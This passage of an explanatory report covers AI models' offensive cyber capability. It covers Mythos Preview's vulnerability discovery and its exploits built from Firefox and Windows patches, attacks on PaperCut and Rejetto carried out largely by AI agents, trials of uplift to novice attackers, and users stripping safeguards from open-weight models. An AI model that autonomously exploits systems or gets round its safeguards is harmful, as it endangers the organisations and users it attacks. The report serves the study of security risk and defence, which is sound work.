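The search also took about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The model therefore seems more likely to have searched for the flaw than remembered it. However, the researchers had assigned each run a different file to focus on, so most runs had little chance of finding this flaw even if the model remembered it.

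Fort gave the OpenBSD code to the same eight models, all of which had spotted the FreeBSD flaw. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained the complete problem, and Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw critical but described the OpenBSD code as secure. If the OpenBSD flaw had matched a common error or a famous old case, more of the models would probably have recognised it. The difference in results suggests that finding FreeBSD's missing check required much less analysis than finding OpenBSD's combination of mistakes.

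Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video. FFmpeg numbers the sections of each video frame, and one number had a special meaning in its internal records. A frame with enough sections would reach that number and cause FFmpeg to misread those records. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, but it only became a vulnerability when developers reorganised the code in 2010.

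Real videos have only a few sections per frame, so ordinary use would not have revealed this flaw either. Automated tests had also missed it for years, although FFmpeg is one of the most heavily tested programs. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

The clearest example of what training may have contributed is the CGIF flaw, where the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 realised that compressing an image could make it larger. Carlini and colleagues point out that an automated test could run every line of CGIF's code and try both sides of every decision without triggering the flaw, which requires a very specific sequence of operations. Claude needed to understand LZW, the compression method that GIF files use. It very likely learned about LZW during training, but from general explanations of how it works, which is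 different from remembering a description of the flaw.

### Closed programs and unfamiliar software

Closed-source programs offer another test because their source code is not public. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from the finished programs, then look for flaws in the reconstruction and check them against the originals. They report finding vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that let an attacker crash servers remotely or take full control of smartphones. The model worked offline, so it could not look anything up.

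Even if these closed programs had no public issue trackers, the model's training data could include information about their flaws from other sources. Users discuss crashes in closed programs on forums, and companies often include open-source code in their products, with any flaws it contains. Anthropic gave no details of the vulnerabilities in its April 2026 account because the programs' makers had not yet fixed them, so outsiders could not check whether any had been publicly reported or discussed before.

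Models may still depend on their training more broadly. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie argue that language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as major browsers, the Linux kernel and popular open-source projects. They expect Mythos Preview to be weakest on industrial control systems, medical devices, regional banking software and other specialised software. But they warn that such software is not necessarily safe, because an attacker with expertise in the field could supply what the model lacks.

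Schneier and Lie give no measurements to support this. A reader commenting below the essay reasonably objects that software in these fields is often so insecure that finding flaws may not require a model like Mythos. OpenBSD and FFmpeg have had decades of scrutiny, but a model that is less familiar with a hospital device might still find mistakes there that nobody has ever looked for.

Tests on older models give the argument some support. *QuiLL* (2025) found that models such as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Phi-4 tended to succeed on the same vulnerabilities, while no model could explain certain others. It concludes that the models generalised along familiar patterns and struggled with rare ones. The overlap could also mean that some flaws are easier than others, for people as well as models. Separating the two explanations would require testing models on flaws of similar difficulty in familiar and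 unfamiliar software.

Anthropic's closed-source finds do not settle this either, because browsers and operating systems do similar jobs whether or not their code is public. A model trained on Firefox and Linux can make a good guess at how a closed competitor works. If Schneier and Lie are right, public bug discussions would help a model least with the kinds of software that people seldom discuss in public, even if the model no longer needed to remember any particular flaw.

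## How fast does a public fix become a working attack?

An attacker who can read the fix for a flaw doesn't need a model that remembers the flaw, because the fix shows where the mistake was. Fernleaf's March commit shortens long captions. Anyone who compares the code before and after the commit can see that the old version had no limit, and can guess that a long caption causes some harm in that version. Security specialists call this *patch diffing*. They can also do it with closed programs, but it takes longer because the vendor publishes the finished program without its source code.

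After finding the change, an attacker still needs a proof of concept and then a working exploit. Few people could do all of this, and even they often needed weeks, which gave users a chance to install the fix.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the time between a fix and a working attack. In 2017, WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked files on Windows computers for ransom, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used networking equipment, took about two weeks in 2023. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

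WannaCry is a poor measure of how long it takes to turn a fix into an attack, though, because its makers used an exploit that was older than the fix. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked that exploit four weeks before the attack. The 59 days mainly show how long many organisations went without installing the fix. Mandiant's figures are a better guide to the time defenders used to have.

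### Eighteen fixes for Firefox

Xiao and colleagues, most of them researchers at Anthropic, tested how much language models shorten this work. They chose Firefox partly because its users are about as well protected as anyone. The browser downloads updates in the background, and the user only has to restart it. But Mozilla develops Firefox in public, and the fixes in the study had been visible for a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. For almost three weeks, anyone could read a fix that ordinary users could not yet install. (Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.)

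The test used 18 fixes to Firefox's script engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages. The fixes reached users in February and March 2026. Each model received the code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but had no internet access. A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old engine and not the new one. An exploit had to read a secret from a file that no web script should be able to reach, and work only on the old engine.

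Claude Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 14 of the 18 flaws. The first took about 12 minutes, and 13 were ready within 40. It then produced working exploits for 8 flaws, the first in just under an hour and the last after roughly 12 hours.

These times come from the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, so someone who tried only once would often wait longer or get nothing. The researchers also tested the models' reliability by running 50 attempts at a proof of concept for every flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded all 50 times on 7 of the 18 flaws. Claude Opus 4.8 and the older Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

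The weaker models did much better at triggering flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.5 produced 2 proofs of concept, and Opus 4.8 produced 11, not far behind Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.8 produced only 2 exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced 1 each.

Carlini and colleagues had already reported a similar gap in April, using flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the same engine. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. These numbers count successful attempts, although people often quote them as counts of flaws, and a model can succeed many times on one flaw. Counted by flaw, the June result was 8 against 1, which is still a large difference but far smaller than the roughly ninetyfold gap in April's successful attempts.

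ExploitBench, a benchmark built outside Anthropic by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, supports the same conclusion. For each of 41 flaws in the script engine of Google's Chrome, it gives a model the vulnerable version and the fix. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so under the same conditions. The only other success on the leaderboard, in 2 cases, depended on a company's private tools.

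Some of the ExploitBench flaws date from 2023, so a model could have learned about them in training. But in at least one case, the model seems unlikely to have relied on memory. Lee had privately discussed a more reliable way to exploit one of these flaws with the person who wrote an earlier exploit for it, and they dismissed the idea as too complicated. Mythos Preview carried out the same plan, and Lee says there was no public information on the technique.

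### Twenty-one fixes for Windows

Windows is a harder target because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Xiao and colleagues selected 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026, after the knowledge cutoffs of all the models they tested. The models received the faulty and repaired files, an automated reconstruction of the code, a list of the changed parts, and Microsoft's short public advisory. To count as successful, an exploit had to give a user with limited permissions complete control of the computer.

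| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: proofs of concept (18 flaws) | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows: proofs of concept (21 flaws) | 15 | 18 |
| Windows: working exploits | 0 | 8 |

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each produced 13 proofs of concept for Windows but no exploits. So all of these models could trigger most of the flaws without the source code, but only Mythos Preview could go on to take control of the machine. Opus 4.8 came close several times, building most of the pieces of an exploit but failing to join them together.

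Mythos Preview's 18 proofs of concept cost about $2,200, or roughly $120 each, and all were ready within six hours. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. That is cheap compared with weeks of a specialist's time, although a buyer would still need to know how to use the exploit. Three attempts at each of the other 13 flaws produced no exploit.

Microsoft's ratings poorly predicted which flaws Mythos Preview could trigger. The company's advisories rate how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and 14 of the 21 flaws had one of the two lower ratings, "less likely" or "unlikely". The model produced proofs of concept for 13 of these 14 and a full exploit for one flaw rated "unlikely". Administrators who postpone fixes because of a low rating would be relying on a judgement about human researchers.

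Xiao and colleagues compared Mythos Preview's speed with that of Autopatch, a Microsoft service that installs updates for organisations, which they consider fairly fast. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's computers, and it forces a restart only on day 11. They estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of these computers received the fix.

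### What the models had and what they lacked

In the Firefox test, the models were given the public change but not the *ticket*, the report in which Mozilla's developers discuss a flaw. Mozilla restricts access to tickets about recognised vulnerabilities. Such a ticket may include the reporter's method of triggering the flaw and the developers' explanation of its cause. With that method, a model could have skipped most of the work on a proof of concept, including for the four flaws on which Mythos Preview failed. The researchers also removed the tests that maintainers had included with their fixes to catch the bug if it returned. Such a test can itself trigger the flaw, so a real attacker might sometimes have more information than the models did.

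A ticket would have helped less with the second half of the work, turning the flaw into a working exploit. ExploitGym, another benchmark that Cheng and colleagues describe, gives models a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, which is roughly what a ticket contains. It covers 898 repaired flaws in Chrome's script engine, the Linux kernel and many other open-source projects. Cheng and colleagues found that, with two hours per task and several standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Some of the flaws may not be exploitable at all.

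Mozilla can only restrict a ticket if somebody recognises that the bug is a vulnerability. Nobody recognised that Fernleaf's bug was one, so its thread stayed public. An attacker who understood that thread would have started with more information than the models had about Firefox.

However, that attacker would first have had to notice the thread, and the tests left out this step. The models received Mozilla's severity rating, which showed that each change fixed a vulnerability, something commit messages often don't reveal. The claim that Mythos Preview could have had an exploit within an hour of a fix becoming public assumes that someone had already picked out the right change.

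The exploits were also not complete attacks. The Firefox tests ran the script engine outside the browser. The full browser has further barriers between a web page and the rest of the computer, and an attacker would generally need another flaw to get past them. The Windows exploits only work for someone who can already run programs on the machine.

The results also depended on access to the models. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected organisations, not the public. The researchers also switched off the public models' safeguards, which normally block some requests of this kind. Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available between about November 2026 and May 2027.

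Xiao and colleagues note that attackers still have to find vulnerable systems, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but argue that scarce expertise limited exploit development more than any other step. If so, removing that limit should make attacks faster even if nothing else changes. Attacks since June give some indication of whether this has happened.

### The Rejetto file server

In October 2026, attackers targeted Rejetto HTTP File Server, a program for sharing files over the web. A flaw in how it protected administrators' logins let an outsider pose as an administrator and take over the server. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers Target Rejetto HFS Flaw That Enables Admin Session Forgery and RCE* (2026), Zach Hanley of the security company Horizon3.ai said the flaw was found using Anthropic's Mythos model.

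News reports stressed that the attacks began a day after Horizon3.ai published details, but the fix and the catalogue entry were much older than those details. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-61500* (2026), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates the entry to 13 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since the CVE entry |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | The CVE entry appears, and Rejetto releases a fix the same month | – |
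| Late September | The researcher Alejandro Ramos publishes a working exploit | About 11 weeks |
| 30 September | Horizon3.ai publishes its explanation | 79 days |
| 1 October | The security company VulnCheck detects the first attempts | 80 days |
| 2 October | Attackers take over a server while another company, GreyNoise, is watching | 81 days |

When the attacks began, attackers could already download a finished exploit, so they didn't need to interpret the fix. The case is therefore good evidence that attackers move quickly once someone publishes an exploit or a full explanation, but it is little evidence of how quickly they can work from a fix alone. For eleven weeks they had the fix and the CVE entry, and there were no known attacks, though someone may have attacked servers that no security company was monitoring.

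VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon described the first attempts as small-scale reconnaissance from a single Chinese internet address, aimed at decoy servers in Japan and the United States. Her colleague Patrick Garrity also reported an attacker in China targeting real servers in the United States. Neither mentioned AI in the statements quoted by The Hacker News.

The takeover on 2 October was more serious. GreyNoise's *99 IPs but a C2 ain’t one* describes how an automated system gained control of the server within two minutes of starting its attack. The attackers later used the server as a relay to collect data from 24 security management servers made by Check Point. They had broken into those servers earlier, by means GreyNoise could not determine, so the Rejetto flaw did not give them that access.

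GreyNoise believes that this group used language models and AI agents to find flaws, write tools and control the machines it had taken over. The evidence is circumstantial. GreyNoise doesn't name a model, and it also saw people typing commands by hand. It suspects that agents working badly together caused some of the odd timing. For example, the attackers set up a second way into the server on 5 October but didn't use it until the 20th. People busy with other victims might have left the same gap. AI reportedly helped discover the Rejetto flaw, but its use in the attacks is only suspected.

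### The PaperCut attacks

The evidence of AI use is much firmer for an attack on PaperCut, a program that manages printing in schools and offices. Its developer published an advisory about two flaws on 27 August 2026. Four days later, according to GreyNoise, an attacker who probably spoke Russian set up an empty workspace and put AI agents to work on the flaws. The agents used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents.

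The attacker downloaded the advisory and both versions of the program, compared them, and developed and tested exploits. Just under four hours after this work began, the agents ran their own commands on a real victim's server. When the full campaign began the next morning, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. They compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations in 48 countries. GreyNoise told SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* that the agents did the overwhelming majority of tasks autonomously, with a handful of apparent human interruptions. A second security company, Blackpoint, which recovered files from the same operation, also described AI-assisted development.

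This is close to what Xiao and colleagues warned about, and the attacker did it without Mythos Preview. But the case does not reliably measure the time from fix to exploit, because other attackers were already using the flaws when PaperCut released its fix, and this one searched the internet for existing exploits before comparing the two versions. GreyNoise does not say in its published summary whether that search turned up anything useful. The flaws let an outsider get past the login and change the program's settings. Exploiting flaws of this kind generally takes less ingenuity than exploiting a memory error in a browser or a kernel.

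The attacker in this campaign needed much more than an exploit to do serious damage. They had to build lists of vulnerable servers, set up a practice network and collect other tools for moving beyond the first machine. GreyNoise saw the attacker gain control of the whole Windows network at only 12 of the hundreds of victims, partly because the attacker had not yet returned to many of the others. A common web firewall stopped the attack on at least one target.

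Other attackers use agents but don't work from a fix. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined one such attacker's records. The attacker's agent, which also ran on a DeepSeek model, downloaded public exploit code and tried it on targets.

### Time to exploitation across many flaws

Single cases can mislead, so security companies also publish averages. The best-known comes from Mandiant, a part of Google that investigates break-ins. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability fell again. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the 2018 figure as 63 days. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) gives the latest figure, based on investigations in 2025, as minus 7 days.

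A negative average means that attackers often exploited flaws before a fix existed, and it can occur even if they have not become faster at turning fixes into attacks. If they exploit one flaw 60 days before its fix and two others 10 and 29 days after theirs, the average is minus 7 days, even though the two N-days took as long as they might have a decade ago. The same flaw can also be exploited both before and after its fix. Help Net Security describes a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint that at least two groups exploited before the fix, and three more afterwards.

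Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* instead measures the time until a flaw enters the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. The large difference between median and mean suggests that some flaws still take months. A flaw can also be listed well after the first attack. The Rejetto flaw entered the catalogue on 30 November, according to Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026), two months after VulnCheck first saw attempts to exploit it.

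Both companies' figures cover 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, so they don't reflect any effect of such models. The decline since 2018 also began well before language models could write exploits. The evidence for 2026 so far is mostly individual reports. For example, a digest from CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency response team, includes a report that attackers exploited a critical flaw in the website software WordPress within hours of its disclosure.

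Attackers also leave most flaws unexploited. Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, but reports that attackers exploited only 0.8% of disclosures. If attackers passed over many of the rest because exploits took too much work to develop, that share should rise as the work gets easier.

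## How much does this help an attacker with little skill?

Specialists could turn a published fix into an attack long before language models existed, so a model mostly saves them time. People who could not write an exploit themselves might gain much more. Researchers call this gain *uplift*, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than with search engines, public collections of exploits and other existing tools.

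Beginners have had ready-made attack tools for decades, so a model's uplift should be measured against what they can do with those tools. Suppose 100 beginners try to break into a practice computer that runs Fernleaf's February version. If nobody has published an exploit, perhaps 2 succeed with existing tools and 20 with a model, an uplift of 18 percentage points. If a working exploit is already online, perhaps 60 succeed without a model and 65 with one. More people get in, but the uplift is only 5 points. A report that a beginner attacked a company with AI therefore doesn't establish uplift, because a downloaded tool might have worked just as well.

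### What an attacker has to do

An attack has several stages, and public text and models help with different ones.

| Stage | What public bug discussions offer | What a model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | A symptom, and sometimes its cause | It can read far more code and text than a person, and recognise things a beginner would miss |
| Confirming it | Sometimes an example that triggers the fault | It can run the program and test its own suspicion |
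| Building an exploit | Usually nothing, unless someone has published one | The strongest models can often write one |
| Choosing and reaching a target | Usually nothing about who runs the software | It can help, but has been less reliable at choosing for itself |
| Avoiding detection | Usually nothing | Little is known, because most tests have no defenders |

A beginner would learn from Fernleaf's thread that long captions crash the program, but not how to turn the crash into control of a computer or where to find people who use Fernleaf.

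The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as TechInformed describes it, concluded that AI could help attackers identify targets and vulnerabilities and write malicious code, but could not reliably carry out a long attack without people. CTech, an Israeli news site, covered an experiment that tested AI agents on ten scenarios modelled on well-known incidents, such as exposed databases and badly configured cloud services. The agents attacked quickly and cheaply when a person gave them a clear target. They did much worse when they had to choose targets and set priorities themselves, so a beginner would have had to supply that judgement.

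### Exploits overnight at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that people without security skills can get exploits from a model comes from Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers there with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find flaws that would let an outsider run programs on a machine, left it working overnight, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. The model did the first three stages in the table with little more than a request from a person.

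These engineers don't represent unskilled criminals well. They work with software for a living, so even if they have never studied security, they can prepare a program for the model to examine and notice when the model goes wrong. They also had a model the public couldn't use, an employer that paid for the computing, and colleagues who test models on this kind of work. They didn't have to reach a victim or avoid detection.

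The account is also an anecdote. Carlini and colleagues don't report how many engineers tried this, how often the model found nothing, or what the same people could have done with older tools. The anecdote is good evidence that someone without security training can get an exploit this way, but it doesn't show how much the model adds to what they could already do.

### Beginners in a controlled trial

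The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial of how much AI helps less-skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 people attempted practice attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. The tasks involved networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half of the participants had AI tools, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half had none.

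Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but this difference could also be due to chance.

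Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack, a pattern Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some basic skills and enough motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those refused had to follow up three times or more.

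RAND does not say in its summary whether the control group could use search engines and public exploits. The trial measured uplift in the sense used here if the group had that access, but probably overstated uplift if it didn't.

Newer systems soon surpassed these results. The trial's participants had eight hours and used AI as a chatbot, which gives advice that a person then has to carry out. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) reports that Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands itself, solved all the same challenges using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Each challenge took under an hour, and the total cost was less than $20.

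The researchers wrote plain requests that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and intervened only when a process got stuck. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. They also think novices can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. In the past, novices could use a known vulnerability only if a better programmer had written the attack for them, but now a model can write it on demand.

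The second study, however, included no novices. The researchers knew that every challenge had a solution, and a beginner might give up sooner or misread what the agent was doing. No one was defending the targets. In one case, a model also used progress that another model had left on the target, so its run was easier than a fresh attempt. The researchers changed both the models and the way people used them, so the two studies don't show how much of the improvement came from each.

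A hacking contest run by the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box allows a rougher comparison. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* gives results for 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams that did not.

| | Teams with AI | Teams without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one challenge | 73% | 46% |
| Challenges solved by the best team, out of 36 | 32 | 36 |

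Across all participants, AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human teams, but among the top 5% the ratio was only 1.69. This fits the idea that AI helps less skilled people most, but teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may already have been more experienced. The advantage was also greatest on medium-difficulty challenges rather than easy ones. Hack The Box warns that beginners can lack the knowledge to check the AI's output.

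### What models can do without an expert

AISI's own tests measure what a model can do without human help. They are relevant to uplift because a beginner who can start such a model should get roughly the results it can achieve alone.

Some of the tests cover single skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty. A technical person with little security experience could usually solve the 18 easiest, and the 8 hardest would normally require at least ten years in the field. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could do apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and began to complete expert-level ones in 2025.

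Another test is a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where an attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. AISI points out that using a larger budget requires no particular technical skill from the person running the model. A beginner could therefore get further by spending more money.

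The best single run in that study reached step 22 of 32. Claude Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. That result made the *International AI Safety Report*'s judgement about long attacks out of date, at least for undefended networks.

Models' cyber capabilities have improved faster than AISI expected. AISI measures the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of 8 months three months earlier. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)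 describes AISI's warning that low-budget evaluations can make a model look less capable than it is.

The simulated attack starts with the attacker already inside the network, so it leaves out choosing a target and breaking in. It also has no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off alarms. A beginner who completed all 32 steps with Mythos Preview might still fail against a company whose staff noticed the intrusion early.

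### Documented attacks

Reports of real attacks show that criminals and governments use AI, but it is rarely clear from them how skilled the attacker was or what the attacker could have done without AI. Most of the cases in the previous section involved flaws that were already public. The attacker that Unit 42 examined relied on downloaded exploit code, as beginners have long done, while the PaperCut attacker's careful preparations suggest some experience.

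Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the company has, for the first time, identified an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that the operation was criminal rather than governmental. Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* adds that Google considered it unlikely that the attacker had used Claude Mythos.

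It is less certain that AI found the flaw than that it wrote the exploit. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* says AI did both, and describes the flaw as a mistaken assumption in the code of a popular open-source administration tool. Google's announcement mentions only the exploit. In 2021, Chen and colleagues predicted that capable models would be good at finding this type of mistake. Google withheld the tool's name, so outsiders can't check whether anyone had already described the flaw in the tool's issue tracker.

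The exploit got around two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity in addition to a password. An attacker would normally still need the password, so even this exploit probably covered only part of an attack.

None of these cases clearly shows a beginner exploiting a flaw that AI had found. The planned mass attack in Google's case suggests an organised criminal group, though its members may have varied in skill.

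Other well-known cases involve governments. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* analyses what appears to be the first publicly known case of AI systems autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets. Ee, Rosen and colleagues write in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* that AI agents have carried out significant portions of state-sponsored campaigns. The Next Web reports that state-backed groups from China, North Korea and Russia are using AI to research vulnerabilities. Such groups already employ specialists, so these cases are weaker evidence that AI replaces skill than that it adds speed and scale.

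### Why the uplift may be small

Many attackers don't need a new flaw. Xiao and colleagues write that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from N-days (flaws that are already publicly known), which have done the most damage on systems that are slow or hard to update, such as medical devices and industrial controls. If such a device has gone without updates for years, a beginner may find a ready-made exploit for it online. Someone with a stolen password may not need an exploit at all. In either case, a model's ability to read old bug threads adds little.

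A beginner who does look for new flaws has to work out which of the model's findings are real. The developers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on phones, cars, televisions and servers, have unusually good records of how hard this is. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan in May 2026. Someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to examine about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

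The curl security team spent several hours on the five. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and a fourth was an ordinary bug. Only the fifth was a vulnerability, and the team gave it the lowest of its four severity ratings. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been "primarily marketing", since it didn't seem significantly better than earlier AI tools.

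That judgement is based on one scan of curl, a heavily tested program. Earlier AI tools had prompted 200 to 300 fixes to curl in the previous eight to ten months and had probably found a dozen or more vulnerabilities, so the easiest flaws were gone. Stenberg also acknowledges that the model might do much better on other software.

A larger scan also found few vulnerabilities, although far fewer of its findings were false alarms. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects for flaws, reported 45 supposed vulnerabilities to curl. Stenberg describes the maintainers' assessment of them in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

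| What the maintainers decided | Mythos Preview, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability, all of low severity | 1 | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a fault, or simply wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 45 |

The scanner correctly reported that a fault existed in 41 of the 45 cases, but it was much worse at judging whether the fault mattered for security. Maintainers have the same difficulty with ordinary bug reports, though they usually make the opposite error, as Fernleaf's developers did. In one case, the scanner got the problem backwards and proposed a fix that would have created the vulnerability it reported, a mistake that a beginner would have had little chance of spotting.

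The count of five depends partly on the maintainers' standards, because they had recently decided to dismiss more of the far-fetched cases they would once have rated low severity. They also assess reports of lesser flaws in public, and Stenberg, in *Scrutinize our assessments*, invites outsiders to challenge their decisions. Still, an attacker would probably have found little of use in the 36 bugs, and perhaps not much in the five vulnerabilities.

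In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic had used the same scanner to find a more serious flaw, a memory error that could let a malicious server run its own programs on a curl user's machine. The maintainers rated its severity high, a rating they had given only twice since 2021, and brought forward their next release to fix it. Stenberg still considered a successful attack unlikely because so many conditions had to hold, and he expected most attempts to only crash the program.

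### Why these obstacles may not last

For some kinds of flaw, a computer can do much of the work of separating real, serious bugs from false or trivial ones. When a program misuses memory, a checking tool can detect the error as it happens, so nobody has to rely on the model's output alone. Carlini and colleagues used such a tool on 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them were real. They then have a second copy of the model review each finding and discard the trivial ones. Human specialists who checked 198 of Mythos Preview's reports gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

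This works less well for curl. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and Stenberg, in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, attributes only 14 of them to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. A memory checker would help little with most of the others. Carlini and colleagues also focused mainly on memory flaws, partly because these are easy to verify, so their accuracy figures may not apply to other kinds of flaws. They still pay professionals to check reports before sending them to maintainers.

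An attacker, however, can discard every finding that doesn't lead to a working exploit, whereas maintainers have to decide whether each report deserves a CVE. Checking whether an exploit works can be automated, as it was in Anthropic's Firefox tests, so that false findings take up computing time rather than a specialist's hours. Many of the curl reports included a working demonstration of the bug, but this proved only that the bug existed, not that it was of any use to an attacker.

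Reports from outsiders have also improved quickly. Stenberg writes that false AI reports to curl have been "practically gone" since spring 2026, and that a much larger number of accurate ones have replaced them. The hundreds of reports that arrived in the following months all involved AI to some extent. According to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), the 14 October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities. That brought curl's total over nearly thirty years to 237, roughly a third of which date from 2026.

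Most people who report flaws to curl are doing so for the first time, and Stenberg does not know how experienced they are. Some may be beginners who could not have found a vulnerability two years ago, but others are surely professionals with better tools. Stenberg thinks "anyone with time and some experimental spirits" can now find security problems, as he wrote in the post where he was unimpressed by Mythos Preview.

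Price is becoming less of a barrier too. Even Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost only about $2,000 each, and some models are far cheaper to run. AISI compared what 100 million tokens on its simulated network would cost at the developers' advertised prices.

| Model | Cost of one run | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | About $85 | No |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | Yes |

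Cheap runs don't always succeed. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far through the network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older. But on the narrower tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

Open-weight models matter most for attackers because their developers cannot withdraw them or monitor their use. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that laboratories also cannot enforce safeguards on weights that people have already downloaded. The Chinese company Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes that users can remove its safety controls and run it without any company's involvement. The security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found it about as good as leading American models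 at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities.

GLM-5.2 was somewhat further behind in government tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. AISI found that it matched Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, on narrow security tasks. It matched Opus 4.5, then about seven months old, on the simulated networks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests of either open model.

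Opus 4.6 was one of two models that solved all of RAND's challenges from plain requests. If GLM-5.2 is about as good, a beginner has probably been able to get similar help from an unmonitored model since June 2026. This is an inference, because AISI did not use RAND's challenges and GLM-5.2 was weaker on long attacks.

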